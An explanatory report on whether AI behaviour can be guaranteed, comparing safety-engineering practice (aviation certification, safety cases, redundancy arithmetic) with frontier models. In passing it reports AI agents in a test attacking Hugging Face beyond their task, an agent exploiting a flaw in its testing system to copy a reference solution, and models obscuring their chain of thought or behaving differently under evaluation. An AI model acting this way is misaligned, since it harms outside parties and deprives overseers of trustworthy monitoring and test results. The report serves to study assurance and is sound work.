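# Can AI behaviour be guaranteed when capability is hard to forecast?

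## What would it mean to guarantee how an AI system behaves?

A guarantee about an AI system is a claim about its behaviour that specifies a scope, assumptions and a degree of confidence. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that such a claim is true. In older safety-critical industries, regulators often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold before anyone may use it. No equivalent exists for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

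That conclusion leaves open which weaker guarantees people could give, and about what. If one person uses "guarantee" to mean a mathematical proof and another uses it to mean a company's testing policy, they will disagree about whether a guarantee is attainable even when they agree on the facts.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, arranged in layers that turn an input such as a sentence into an output. Programmers write the code that adjusts the weights, but not the rules the finished model uses to answer a question.

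Development starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information but does not yet work well as an assistant.

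Much of the remaining training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Then they build the model into a system by adding a chat window, filters, web access and other tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5.

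Developers train a model without a list of what it will be able to do. As a network gets better at predicting text, it may learn translation, chemistry or programming, because each helps it predict some of the text. Developers know the training objective in advance, but they find out which abilities it produced by testing the model.

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple optimisation step that a computer repeats an enormous number of times. He compares studying the resulting system to neuroscience, in which researchers find small mechanisms but cannot describe how the whole works in terms they fully understand. He writes that OpenAI's researchers make testable predictions, but their large training runs remain experiments whose results sometimes surprise them and become harder to interpret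 as the systems become more capable. Current algorithms also improve easily measured abilities faster than abilities that are hard to quantify, which suggests that the abilities developers see most clearly are not representative of everything the systems can do.

Pachocki has first-hand experience of these training runs that few outsiders can match, but his essay is still testimony. He does not count how many predictions held and how many failed, so the record of published forecasts is better evidence of how often predictions hold.

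### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do when someone uses or prompts it as effectively as possible. Disposition, which Bengio and colleagues call "propensity", is what it tends to do in given circumstances. An assistant with access to a command line can erase a disk, but whether it erases anything important when a user asks it to free up space depends on its disposition. A system's dispositions hardly matter for a harm it cannot cause, but once it can cause that harm, a guarantee needs evidence about its dispositions or the barriers around it.

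Developers measure capability largely with benchmarks, standardised tests that let them compare models on the same tasks. A score can overstate capability if the training data contained the test questions or if a multiple-choice format allows shortcuts. It can also understate capability if elicitation is poor. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability with prompting, tools or further training.

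Discussions of AI progress often use two other quantities, time horizon and training compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is an input and does not directly measure ability, but forecasters and regulators use it partly because they can know it before a training run has finished, when there is no model to test.

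Disposition is harder to determine than capability. Pachocki's essay describes two ways developers try to instil good conduct. One is to use reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that fits a written specification. This works well in the average case, but it depends on how fully the training covered situations like those the model meets later. The other is to build on what the model learned about decent conduct from its pretraining data. However, intensive training on difficult objectives can teach the model to shift its well-meaning reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal.

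Pachocki's main example is an incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. One trained disposition carried over to the new situation while a closely related one did not. Pachocki concedes that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which might have let developers predict which disposition would hold. He doubts that researchers will find one soon without the help of more powerful AI.

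OpenAI's main substitute for such a theory has been to read its models' chain of thought for signs of bad intent. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less because newer models do more without written reasoning and are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a developer claims that an AI assistant working on a user's computer "will not delete files outside its folder". Before any evidence can count for or against this claim, someone has to decide what it means. Overwriting a file may or may not count as deletion, and the same is true of running a script the assistant wrote last week or following a link inside the folder to a file elsewhere. A precise statement of what a system must and must not do is called a specification. A competent programmer could write one for this claim in an afternoon, but nobody knows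 how to write one for "this assistant will not cause harm".

A full guarantee has six parts. With invented figures, they might look like this for the file assistant.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No command from the assistant deletes, empties or overwrites a file outside the project folder |
| Scope | One version of the model, one operating system, a file tool and a command line, no internet access |
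| Assumptions | Real sessions resemble the test sessions; the log captures every command |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent test sessions without a single violation |
| Confidence | 95% that the true rate is below about one session in 1,000 |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, the tools or the operating system, and six months in any case |

The parts of a guarantee trade off against one another. A company can become much more confident in its claim by adding assumptions, but one such as "no user ever pastes in text from a stranger" would make the claim nearly useless. A guarantee can also expire when one of its assumptions stops being true, which is easy to forget with software because a program doesn't wear out the way a brake pad does.

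### From proof to promise

The table describes a statistical bound, one of four strengths a guarantee can have. If violations occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, so 3,000 sessions without a violation rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about one in 1,000. That may be enough for one careful user, but at a million sessions a day, the same bound allows up to about a thousand violations daily. The bound also holds only as long as the sessions resemble those in the test.

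A proof over every input in a set is stronger, since it needs no sample. For the file assistant, the easiest thing to prove something about is a small checking program between the assistant and the disk. This program works out which file each command would really touch and blocks the command if the file is outside the folder. A proof could establish that it lets no forbidden command through, whatever text the model produces. Proving that the model's own weights never produce such a command, on any input, would take far more work. The proof about the checking program still depends on assumptions, above all that the program is the only route to the disk. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, describes an agent that was given the task of recreating a software package. It discovered an unknown vulnerability in the testing system, used it to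 reach the original package, and copied that into its submission. An assistant that found a similar gap could delete files outside the folder even though the proof was still valid.

An argued case combines different kinds of evidence. Its developed form, the safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Here the argument might be that tests show forbidden commands to be rare, that a code review supports the checking program, and that nightly backups limit the loss if both fail. The strength of the case depends on judgement about how the evidence fits together. For example, multiplying the rate of forbidden commands by the rate at which the checking program fails gives the rate at which such commands get through only if the two are independent. They are not if the assistant probes for gaps and issues the forbidden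 command when it has found one.

The weakest of the four is a promise about procedure. The company promises to run 3,000 sessions on every new version before release, and to withdraw the file tool within a day of a confirmed deletion. This promise covers only the company's conduct, so the company could keep it even if the assistant deleted somebody's photographs. But a company can make such a promise about models that do not exist yet. Pachocki's remedy is of this kind. He wants voluntary commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to grow into widely mandated safety bars that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

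This ordering reflects logical strength, not necessarily practical value. A proof that rests on a doubtful assumption may protect a user less than a well-run test.

### Levels of predictability

A guarantee needs some kind of prediction, and some kinds are much harder than others. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) describes a range from a single query to a single system up to the whole field of AI several years ahead. Predictions differ in granularity (one input, a batch of inputs, many systems together), in horizon (how far ahead the outcome lies), and in whether the system exists yet. A filter that estimates whether a prompt will produce unsafe output has a horizon close to zero. A company that estimates the accuracy of a language model it has not yet trained is predicting much further ahead, about a system that does not exist.

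The aim is to predict whether the outcome will be valid, meaning correct, safe or otherwise acceptable by some measure. This requires less than predicting the exact output. For example, someone may not know what an assistant will write next but still be confident that it will not access a file outside its folder.

They define the unpredictability of a system through the best forecaster available. In the simplest case, with i for the task, s for the system, u for the user and v for the observed outcome, it is

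Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here p̂ is a forecaster that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes V, S is a penalty for forecasts that miss, E is the average over cases, and the minimum is taken over all forecasters of a given type and budget. Unpredictability therefore depends on the forecaster, and a better method can reduce it, though some may remain whatever the method. If an outcome has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster that knows this still averages 0.21 on the Brier score, a squared-error penalty for which zero is perfect. A low Q is not good in itself, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

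Zhou and colleagues describe six imaginary self-driving cars, each with the same average success rate of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so its owner can keep it off winding roads. Another fails in no pattern that a simple forecaster can pick up. A guarantee stated as an average would be identical for both cars, but only the first car's owner could do much with it. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a system will predictably perform well its validity envelope. Formally, this is the largest set of cases in which expected validity is at least some level ω and the forecaster's error is at most some level σ. It is a mathematical version of the "scope" line in the table.

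How well this works in practice is less settled. In one reported case, a small forecaster predicted whether variants of GPT-3, by now a very old model, would succeed at reformatting data. Refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, but more than half of the failures still got through.

The same paper argues that full verification is no longer feasible for general-purpose systems, partly because no specification exists to verify them against. This seems right if verification must cover everything such a system might do. The argument is weaker for a narrow prohibition like the one on deleting files, because somebody can write that specification.

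### Frozen models, changing products and models to come

Whether a guarantee requires forecasting what future systems will be able to do depends on what it covers. A guarantee about one frozen model in one setting, with the weights, tools and kinds of user all fixed, requires no such forecast because everything it refers to already exists. Testers may miss rare failures or fail to elicit the model's full capabilities, but these are errors in measuring an existing system.

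An AI product can keep the same name while the system behind it changes. Developers continue to fine-tune models after release and connect them to new tools and sources of information. A one-year guarantee must therefore either lapse at each update until someone has gathered new evidence, or rely on a forecast of how much the updates can change the product's behaviour.

Models that have not been built cannot be tested. A company that claims its safeguards will be adequate for its next model is making a claim about what the model could attempt as well as what the safeguards can stop. The proof about the checking program covers every possible command, including those of any future model, but it assumes that the model can find no other route to the disk. That assumption may not hold for a future model that is better at finding routes.

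Freezing the weights removes the need for a forecast only while the system's surroundings stay fixed too. Capability, meaning what a system can do when used as effectively as possible, can rise without any change to the model if users add a new tool, share a better prompt, or run it with more computing power. The arrival of other AI systems has a similar effect. Pachocki notes that the ecosystem around these models is changing very quickly, and that AIs trained today have to be robust to interacting with a variety of other AIs. Suppose the file assistant's developer freezes it in January, and in June a user connects it to another company's agent, which has its own disk access. The assistant asks the agent to tidy up, and the agent deletes a file outside the folder without any command passing through the checking program. For a January guarantee to still protect the user in June, the developer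 would have had to forecast what other companies' agents could do by then, or exclude such connections from the guarantee's scope.

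## How does safety engineering guarantee a system, and where does a frontier model fail to fit?

Engineers who build flight controls, railway signals and reactor protection systems have an established process for guaranteeing them. They begin by describing the environment where the system will operate, and they end with a written argument that a regulator can challenge before the system enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out this process in eight steps and ask how much of it applies to AI. Both specialise in assuring critical systems and describe themselves as outsiders to AI research.

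They find two difficulties. Machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from data instead of written rules, undermines the later steps, which depend on knowing how the system works. General-purpose models, which they call foundation models, also undermine the earlier steps, because other companies will build them into products that their developers know nothing about. Frontier models have both of these problems, neither of which affects a conventional autopilot.

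### The environment and the requirements

The first step is to describe the system's environment. For an autopilot, this includes the rest of the aircraft, its aerodynamics and structure, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, and the people at the controls. Engineers design autopilots for trained pilots, not for the general public.

The environment comes first because that is where harm happens. The same command to lower the nose might be harmless in one aircraft and fatal in another. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, which it assesses only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

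A frontier model comes with no such description. The same weights may help a pupil with an essay and administer a company's servers. Even a developer's own test can have a wider environment than its designers planned for, as the OpenAI agents showed in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face's systems. Those who build the model into a product are best placed to describe its environment, so Bloomfield and Rushby assign the first five steps to them. They suggest that the model's developer can usefully contribute general claims about the model that product builders can rely on.

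The boundary should also include how the service reaches its users. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a security company's faulty update disabled millions of computers worldwide. An AI service with a similar reach could do similar damage through an ordinary software fault, regardless of its model's capabilities.

The second step is to write the system requirements, which state the effects the system should have on its environment. For example, an autopilot in altitude-hold mode must keep the aircraft within some range of a chosen altitude. This requirement does not specify how the autopilot should do this, and anyone with an altimeter can check whether it is met.

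Frontier developers work in nearly the opposite order, since they discover what a model can do only after training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI systems also have no stable ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer to score them against. Evaluators then claim instead that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That claim can be reasonable, but often nobody has certified the people or the older software either.

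### Hazards and the design basis

The third step is hazard analysis, in which engineers look for circumstances in the environment and the requirements that could together lead to harm. For the autopilot, one hazard is a nose-down movement that nobody commanded. Engineers can work backwards from this event to the combinations of faults that would produce it, or forwards from each component to the consequences of its failure. For both methods, they need to know what the components are and how they fail.

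Because no analyst can list every storm or earthquake a system might meet, the nuclear industry uses a design basis, the set of worst-case events that a system must withstand. Engineers choose the largest credible tsunami, or the heaviest object that could plausibly strike the reactor building, and design for that. A sea wall that holds back the largest wave will hold back every smaller one, so a single calculation covers an unlimited number of cases.

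The method depends on a judgement about which events are credible, and that judgement can be wrong. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the one in the plant's design basis. But tsunamis can at least be ranked by height, and a plant that can withstand a ten-metre wave can also withstand a five-metre one. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the relevant events for AI may vary along many dimensions, so it may be difficult to list a set that covers them adequately. Prompts cannot be ranked on a single scale in this way, so a model that handles one safely may still fail on another. For example, it may refuse a blunt request for dangerous instructions and then comply when the same request is written as a poem.

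An engineer can look up how far and how fast an autopilot can move the control surfaces, which determines the worst it can do. For an AI agent, the worst case depends on its tools and its capability, and the developer learns about its capability by testing. Because the finished model can't be tested while it is still in training, any design basis for it includes a capability forecast, whether or not anyone has written it down.

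In their safety commitments, companies consider worst cases, mainly malicious people using very capable models. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the companies and governments behind these commitments had not explained how they chose those cases. The two also want hazard analysis of representative uses, partly because a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

Safety engineers also distinguish between surviving events inside the design basis and surviving events outside it. They often achieve the first with spare components and fault-tolerant designs. Surviving unforeseen events is much harder. Making a system more varied and giving it spare resources may help, but it can also add cost and make the system less suited to the events its designers foresaw.

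### How rarely a system may fail

Step four turns the hazards into safety requirements, including acceptable rates of failure. For example, a failure that could destroy an airliner should not occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Regulators usually express this as a rate below one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour.

The words and the number agree reasonably well. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. At one failure per billion hours, the expected number of failures in that time is 0.09. Regulators originally derived the figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these due to aircraft systems. They assumed that an airliner has around 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they divided the system-caused rate of one per ten million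 hours by 100.

Most failures are less serious and have looser targets. Aviation sorts software and electronics into five design assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. It defines them differently for equipment that works continuously and equipment that operates only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown valve.

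| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed (occasional use) | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The level determines how engineers must develop the system, as well as how well it must perform. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that engineers cannot get from everyday reliability to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by trying harder with everyday methods. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a rate either, because by the rule of three it would take about three billion hours without a failure. The confidence comes from conservative design, an understanding of how the system works, and a very large investment in assurance.

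A frontier model has no agreed target for the rate of catastrophic failures, and it isn't obvious what unit the target should use. A rate per query seems natural for a chatbot, though at 10⁻⁹ per query, a service that answered a billion queries a day would still average one catastrophe a day. An agent that works unattended for a week might need a rate per hour or per task.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish a document explaining how it makes such decisions. Tolerance varies widely between technologies, and people accept deaths from cars more readily than deaths from trains or aircraft. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the tolerable level of deaths from autonomous vehicles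 is 100 times lower than for accidents that human drivers cause.

### What redundancy buys

Safety requirements also call for defence in depth, which means several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead directly to harm. In civil aviation, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Engineers can meet this requirement with a second channel that takes over when the first fails.

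Suppose that each channel fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or one in 100 million. Two mediocre channels have produced an excellent system.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, a mistake in a common requirement, or the same misreading of a manual by two maintenance crews. The chance of losing both channels becomes

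(0.05 × 10⁻⁴) + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

which is about one in 200,000. The system is now roughly 500 times worse than the independent calculation suggested, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. A third channel that is exposed to the same causes would leave the figure almost unchanged. To keep shared causes from contributing more than one double failure in 100 million demands, the engineers would have to ensure that no more than one channel failure in 10,000 had such a cause.

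Engineers try to reduce the shared portion with diversity, for example by having separate teams develop the two channels. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this makes systems more reliable, but they consider it very difficult to quantify the gain or to show that diversity helps in a particular instance. A guarantee needs both safety and justified confidence in that safety, and they conclude that diversity probably adds a good deal to the safety but rather less to the confidence.

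This matters for proposals to have one AI model check another. Two copies of the same model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the other. Models from different companies should differ more, but they have probably learned from much of the same public text, and nobody can reliably estimate what share of their failures coincides on the inputs that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a guard where checking a result is easier than producing it. A guard is a simpler, separately assured component that checks or blocks what another component does. In 2024 they found that the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined did not mention guards. These frameworks relied on weak testing and on adjustments to the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby criticise as trusting the model to guard against its own failures.

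### Wrong requirements and the 737 MAX

In step five, requirements validation, engineers try to establish that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. This usually takes several rounds because solutions introduce hazards of their own. If engineers add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, for example, they then have to consider what happens when it fails. They repeat the analysis until they find no new problems.

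Bloomfield and Rushby trace all accidents of modern aircraft to faulty validation of requirements and to failures in the organisations responsible. The faulty validation may in turn point to mistakes in the environment description or the hazard analysis. They report that no accident has come from a failure to verify that an implementation met its requirements, but they do not list the accidents behind this broad claim. They presumably mean only accidents in which the aircraft's own systems were at fault, since many others result from weather, maintenance or pilot error.

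The Boeing 737 MAX is the main example. Its flight control software had a function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, the pilots could not recover, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The software met its requirements, but those requirements did not cover the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor, even though the rule on catastrophic failures is about single faults. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it, so the description of the environment was wrong too.

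A reviewer could have compared the MCAS code with its specification line by line and found nothing wrong. This is a warning against relying chiefly on formal proof to make AI safe. Bloomfield and Rushby raise it against one prominent proposal of that kind, which explicitly covers only the environment, the safety requirements and verification. The proposal leaves out hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall case, which they regard as the most important parts and the most prone to failure.

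Aircraft manufacturers do well at verification because they understand their own implementations, so their record does not show that verification would be the easy part for a frontier model. Validation is difficult for a general-purpose model because a reviewer cannot show that the requirements cover all the hazards when nobody has settled the uses that would create them.

### How the system works and whether it works as intended

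In step six, engineers describe how the system is to work, in what Bloomfield and Rushby call the system specification. For the autopilot, it might state which sensors the altitude-hold mode reads, how it combines their readings, and what it does when two sensors disagree. If the engineers notice something hazardous while writing the specification, they report it to the people responsible for the whole system, who may add a safety requirement and reopen the validation.

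A developer can describe a frontier model's architecture and training in great detail, but this is like knowing which kind of processor an autopilot uses. No document describes how the model turns inputs into decisions.

Step seven is implementation and verification, where engineers show that the finished system meets its safety requirements. Aircraft software teams mostly use fairly basic techniques. They review code, analyse it without running it, and test it, with very little formal proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it.

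Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies that want to certify neural networks, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why some of these techniques work less well on them. In conventional software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and are suspicious of any code that no requirement explains. They can't do this with a deep network's weights because people can't interpret the individual numbers. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of a program that the tests have exercised. If a branch of the code has never run, either a test is missing or the branch shouldn't be there. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

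The remaining option is to treat the network as a closed box and examine its outputs. Developers test it on random inputs, check whether small disturbances change its answers, and employ red teams, people who deliberately try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods provide very low confidence. In their view, the field lacks theories for getting from a measured result to a useful claim. A conventional tester who finds no errors with a recognised coverage method can cite a theory of what that result rules out. There is no comparable theory of what it implies about the next 200 hours, or about a different team, when a red team finds no way through a model's safeguards after 200 hours.

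The eighth and last step is the assurance case, usually called a safety case in safety work, which is the argument that the other seven steps are sufficient. It should establish how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An autopilot's case might support a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, with 95% confidence that the assessment is right. A developer can write a case for a frontier model too, but if the environment is unknown and the verification is weak, the developer can only record those gaps and argue from the remaining evidence.

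### Has AI broken the method or ignored it?

Experts in this process draw different conclusions from the mismatch. Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional logic is not enough on its own. Classical safety cases depend on components whose behaviour engineers understand and on a configuration that stays fixed after approval. Modern AI systems have neither, and a product's owner may not even control updates to the model inside it. They acknowledge that older safety cases already handle probability, human operators and gradual drift, but they object to reasoning that requires someone to trace a behaviour to its cause.

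A frontier model may also respond to being tested. With an autopilot, engineers know exactly which signals would reveal that it is on a test rig. If a model can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it, the results no longer show how the model will behave in ordinary use. Traditional verification has no step for this. The closest parallel in older engineering is probably security work, though there the adversary is a person outside the system.

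Some safety engineers, by contrast, think the AI field has skipped a method it could have used. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, argues that established safety practice applies to both narrow and general-purpose AI, and that AI's complexity makes rigour more necessary. BIG stands for balanced (the argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (it connects the technical evidence with the social setting) and grounded (it rests on long-established safety norms).

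A claim about a model is therefore part of a larger argument. At the top is an ethical case about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below it is a case about the whole system in its setting, including its hazards, human operators and any monitoring, and below that is a case about the AI model. Habli and colleagues criticise recent work on frontier safety cases for staying near the bottom level, where it assesses whether a model has some dangerous capability in isolation from any particular deployment. They argue that a model that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon causes harm only if it reaches someone with hostile intentions and the necessary resources, so the risk also depends on the system and society around the model.

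A satellite that detects wildfires shows how the approach works. A neural network on board examines images and sends an alert to the ground. Its designers identified two hazards, that the emergency services miss a fire or that they go to one that doesn't exist. From these they derived requirements that anyone can check:

- The service must locate an active fire to within 200 metres.
- It must inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
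- It must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest.
- It must raise no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month.

People can write these requirements and judge whether they address the hazards without understanding the network's weights. Habli and colleagues also recommend studying how people actually work before automating what they do. In one intensive care study, the written procedure required nurses to have a prescription before giving a drug, but in emergencies doctors sometimes told them to proceed and wrote the prescription later. An AI system that always required the prescription first would follow the procedure but might delay urgent treatment.

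This makes a good case that much of the method still works when someone decides what the AI is for. But the wildfire network has only one task, and its targets are many orders of magnitude looser than 10⁻⁹. Habli and colleagues also include the safety of general-purpose models in their structure. As evidence for it, they propose evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, and they call the available argument templates preliminary. Their structure identifies what a frontier model's evidence would have to support, but that evidence comes largely from the closed-box methods that Bloomfield and Rushby consider weak.

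### Achiam's challenge and Byrnes's reply

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. He said that people who worry about human extinction from AI had rejected those practices wholesale, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such a clever group had ever made. A year later he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out particular behaviours and error tolerances for each area of application.

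Achiam was partly addressing Steven Byrnes, who replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that could do the work of highly capable people, up to founding and running a company unaided. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe spacecraft. He does not claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering.

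By his account, those colleagues had a model that calculated the device's performance from the tolerances of its parts, and it firmly predicted that the device would work. They then heated the device, shook it, irradiated it and put it in a vacuum. They wanted many measurements to compare with the model's predictions, not just a pass, because a discrepancy could reveal something nobody had thought of. This lets a team justify confidence in an instrument that it cannot test in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand.

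Byrnes thinks Achiam's specification is impossible for AGI. In 1994, nobody could have given Jeff Bezos instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI that founded and ran innovative companies would likewise be valuable because it did things its makers had not imagined. A bridge designer knows how far a bridge may sway in a given wind, but there is no comparable specification of what such an AI should be doing at a given time.

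Byrnes nevertheless regards the engineers' standard of understanding as the bare minimum. Developers can test an AGI in restricted conditions, as the probe's engineers could test a sensor in a laboratory. But once many such systems operate freely in the world with an opportunity to entrench their power, a mistake may be irreversible. Byrnes suggests that the specification would have to concern the AI's motivation or disposition rather than its individual actions. He admits he does not know what such a specification would look like, and thinks no existing AI company has the capability or the culture to do the work.

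One response is to specify only what the AI must not do. A commenter on the post recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts using these methods identify unwanted outcomes and the states that make them possible, and leave everything else open. Byrnes answers that a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it follows only their letter. If it reliably follows their spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably follows either the letter or the spirit.

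This reply is stronger against a broad prohibition, such as "do not break the law", than against a narrow one that something outside the AI can enforce. The file assistant doesn't need to understand the spirit of the rule against deleting other people's files if a checking program controls every route to the disk. Byrnes could fairly respond that an AI running a company would need far too many routes for this to work. Who is right then depends on how much freedom the AI's owners give it.

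Another commenter proposes very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single language model response resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. Byrnes considers this better than nothing, but compares it to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour when the car will eventually be driven in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, which is doing a particular thing in a particular situation, from robustness, which is continuing to do it when the situation changes. He accepts that developers might achieve reliability with language models, but on robustness he points to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, which developers have not eliminated despite years of work.

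Gradual progress does not remove the problem either, in his view. If you fear that a nuclear weapon of a certain yield could ignite the atmosphere, a safe test at a tenth of that yield is little evidence that the full explosion would be safe. The analogy holds if AI systems become dangerous at a threshold. If their failures instead become more frequent and larger as their capability grows, earlier systems would give more warning than the analogy suggests.

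A third commenter is more hopeful because a data centre would run a population of AIs. If 99.9% of them behaved well, engineers could apply what they know about building reliable systems from unreliable parts. As the earlier arithmetic shows, this depends heavily on the AIs failing independently. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights, so a flaw in those weights is a common cause of failure.

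Developers of today's products now do part of what Achiam proposed. Another commenter notes that much of the safety work on systems such as ChatGPT consists of writing a large document about how the model should behave when someone asks for medical advice or a bioweapon, and that the document grows as models become more capable. This document supplies some of the requirements called for in the eight steps. Developers then train the model to follow the document, but training does not verify that it does.

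### Machine learning in narrow roles

Regulators already allow machine learning in aircraft and cars, under conditions that restore as much of the traditional method as possible. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the approaches of the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA began by writing general guidance, while the FAA preferred to learn from individual projects.

One of those projects is a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a function at level D, near the bottom of the aviation scale, because the pilot can ignore the advice. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. They then agreed on which evidence would demonstrate compliance. The FAA intends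 to start with networks like this one, which stop learning before installation.

EASA would at first accept only applications with no machine-learning items at criticality levels A or B, according to a comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues that appears to date from 2025. It also limited applications to offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service. Applicants must show that their data represent the intended operating conditions and provide quantified bounds on the network's performance on new inputs. They cannot claim a lower assurance level for a network simply because it is a small part of a larger system.

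This framework was still being developed in autumn 2026. In a September paper for an Asia-Pacific aviation conference, EASA (2026) acknowledges that the usual cascade of requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, but insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. The agency had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the different branches of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations that do not require a human user to be present.

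EASA has set objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. An industry standard might supply some of these tools and methods. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE gave June 2026 as the target for publishing their guidelines on machine learning in aircraft. It is unclear whether they met that target.

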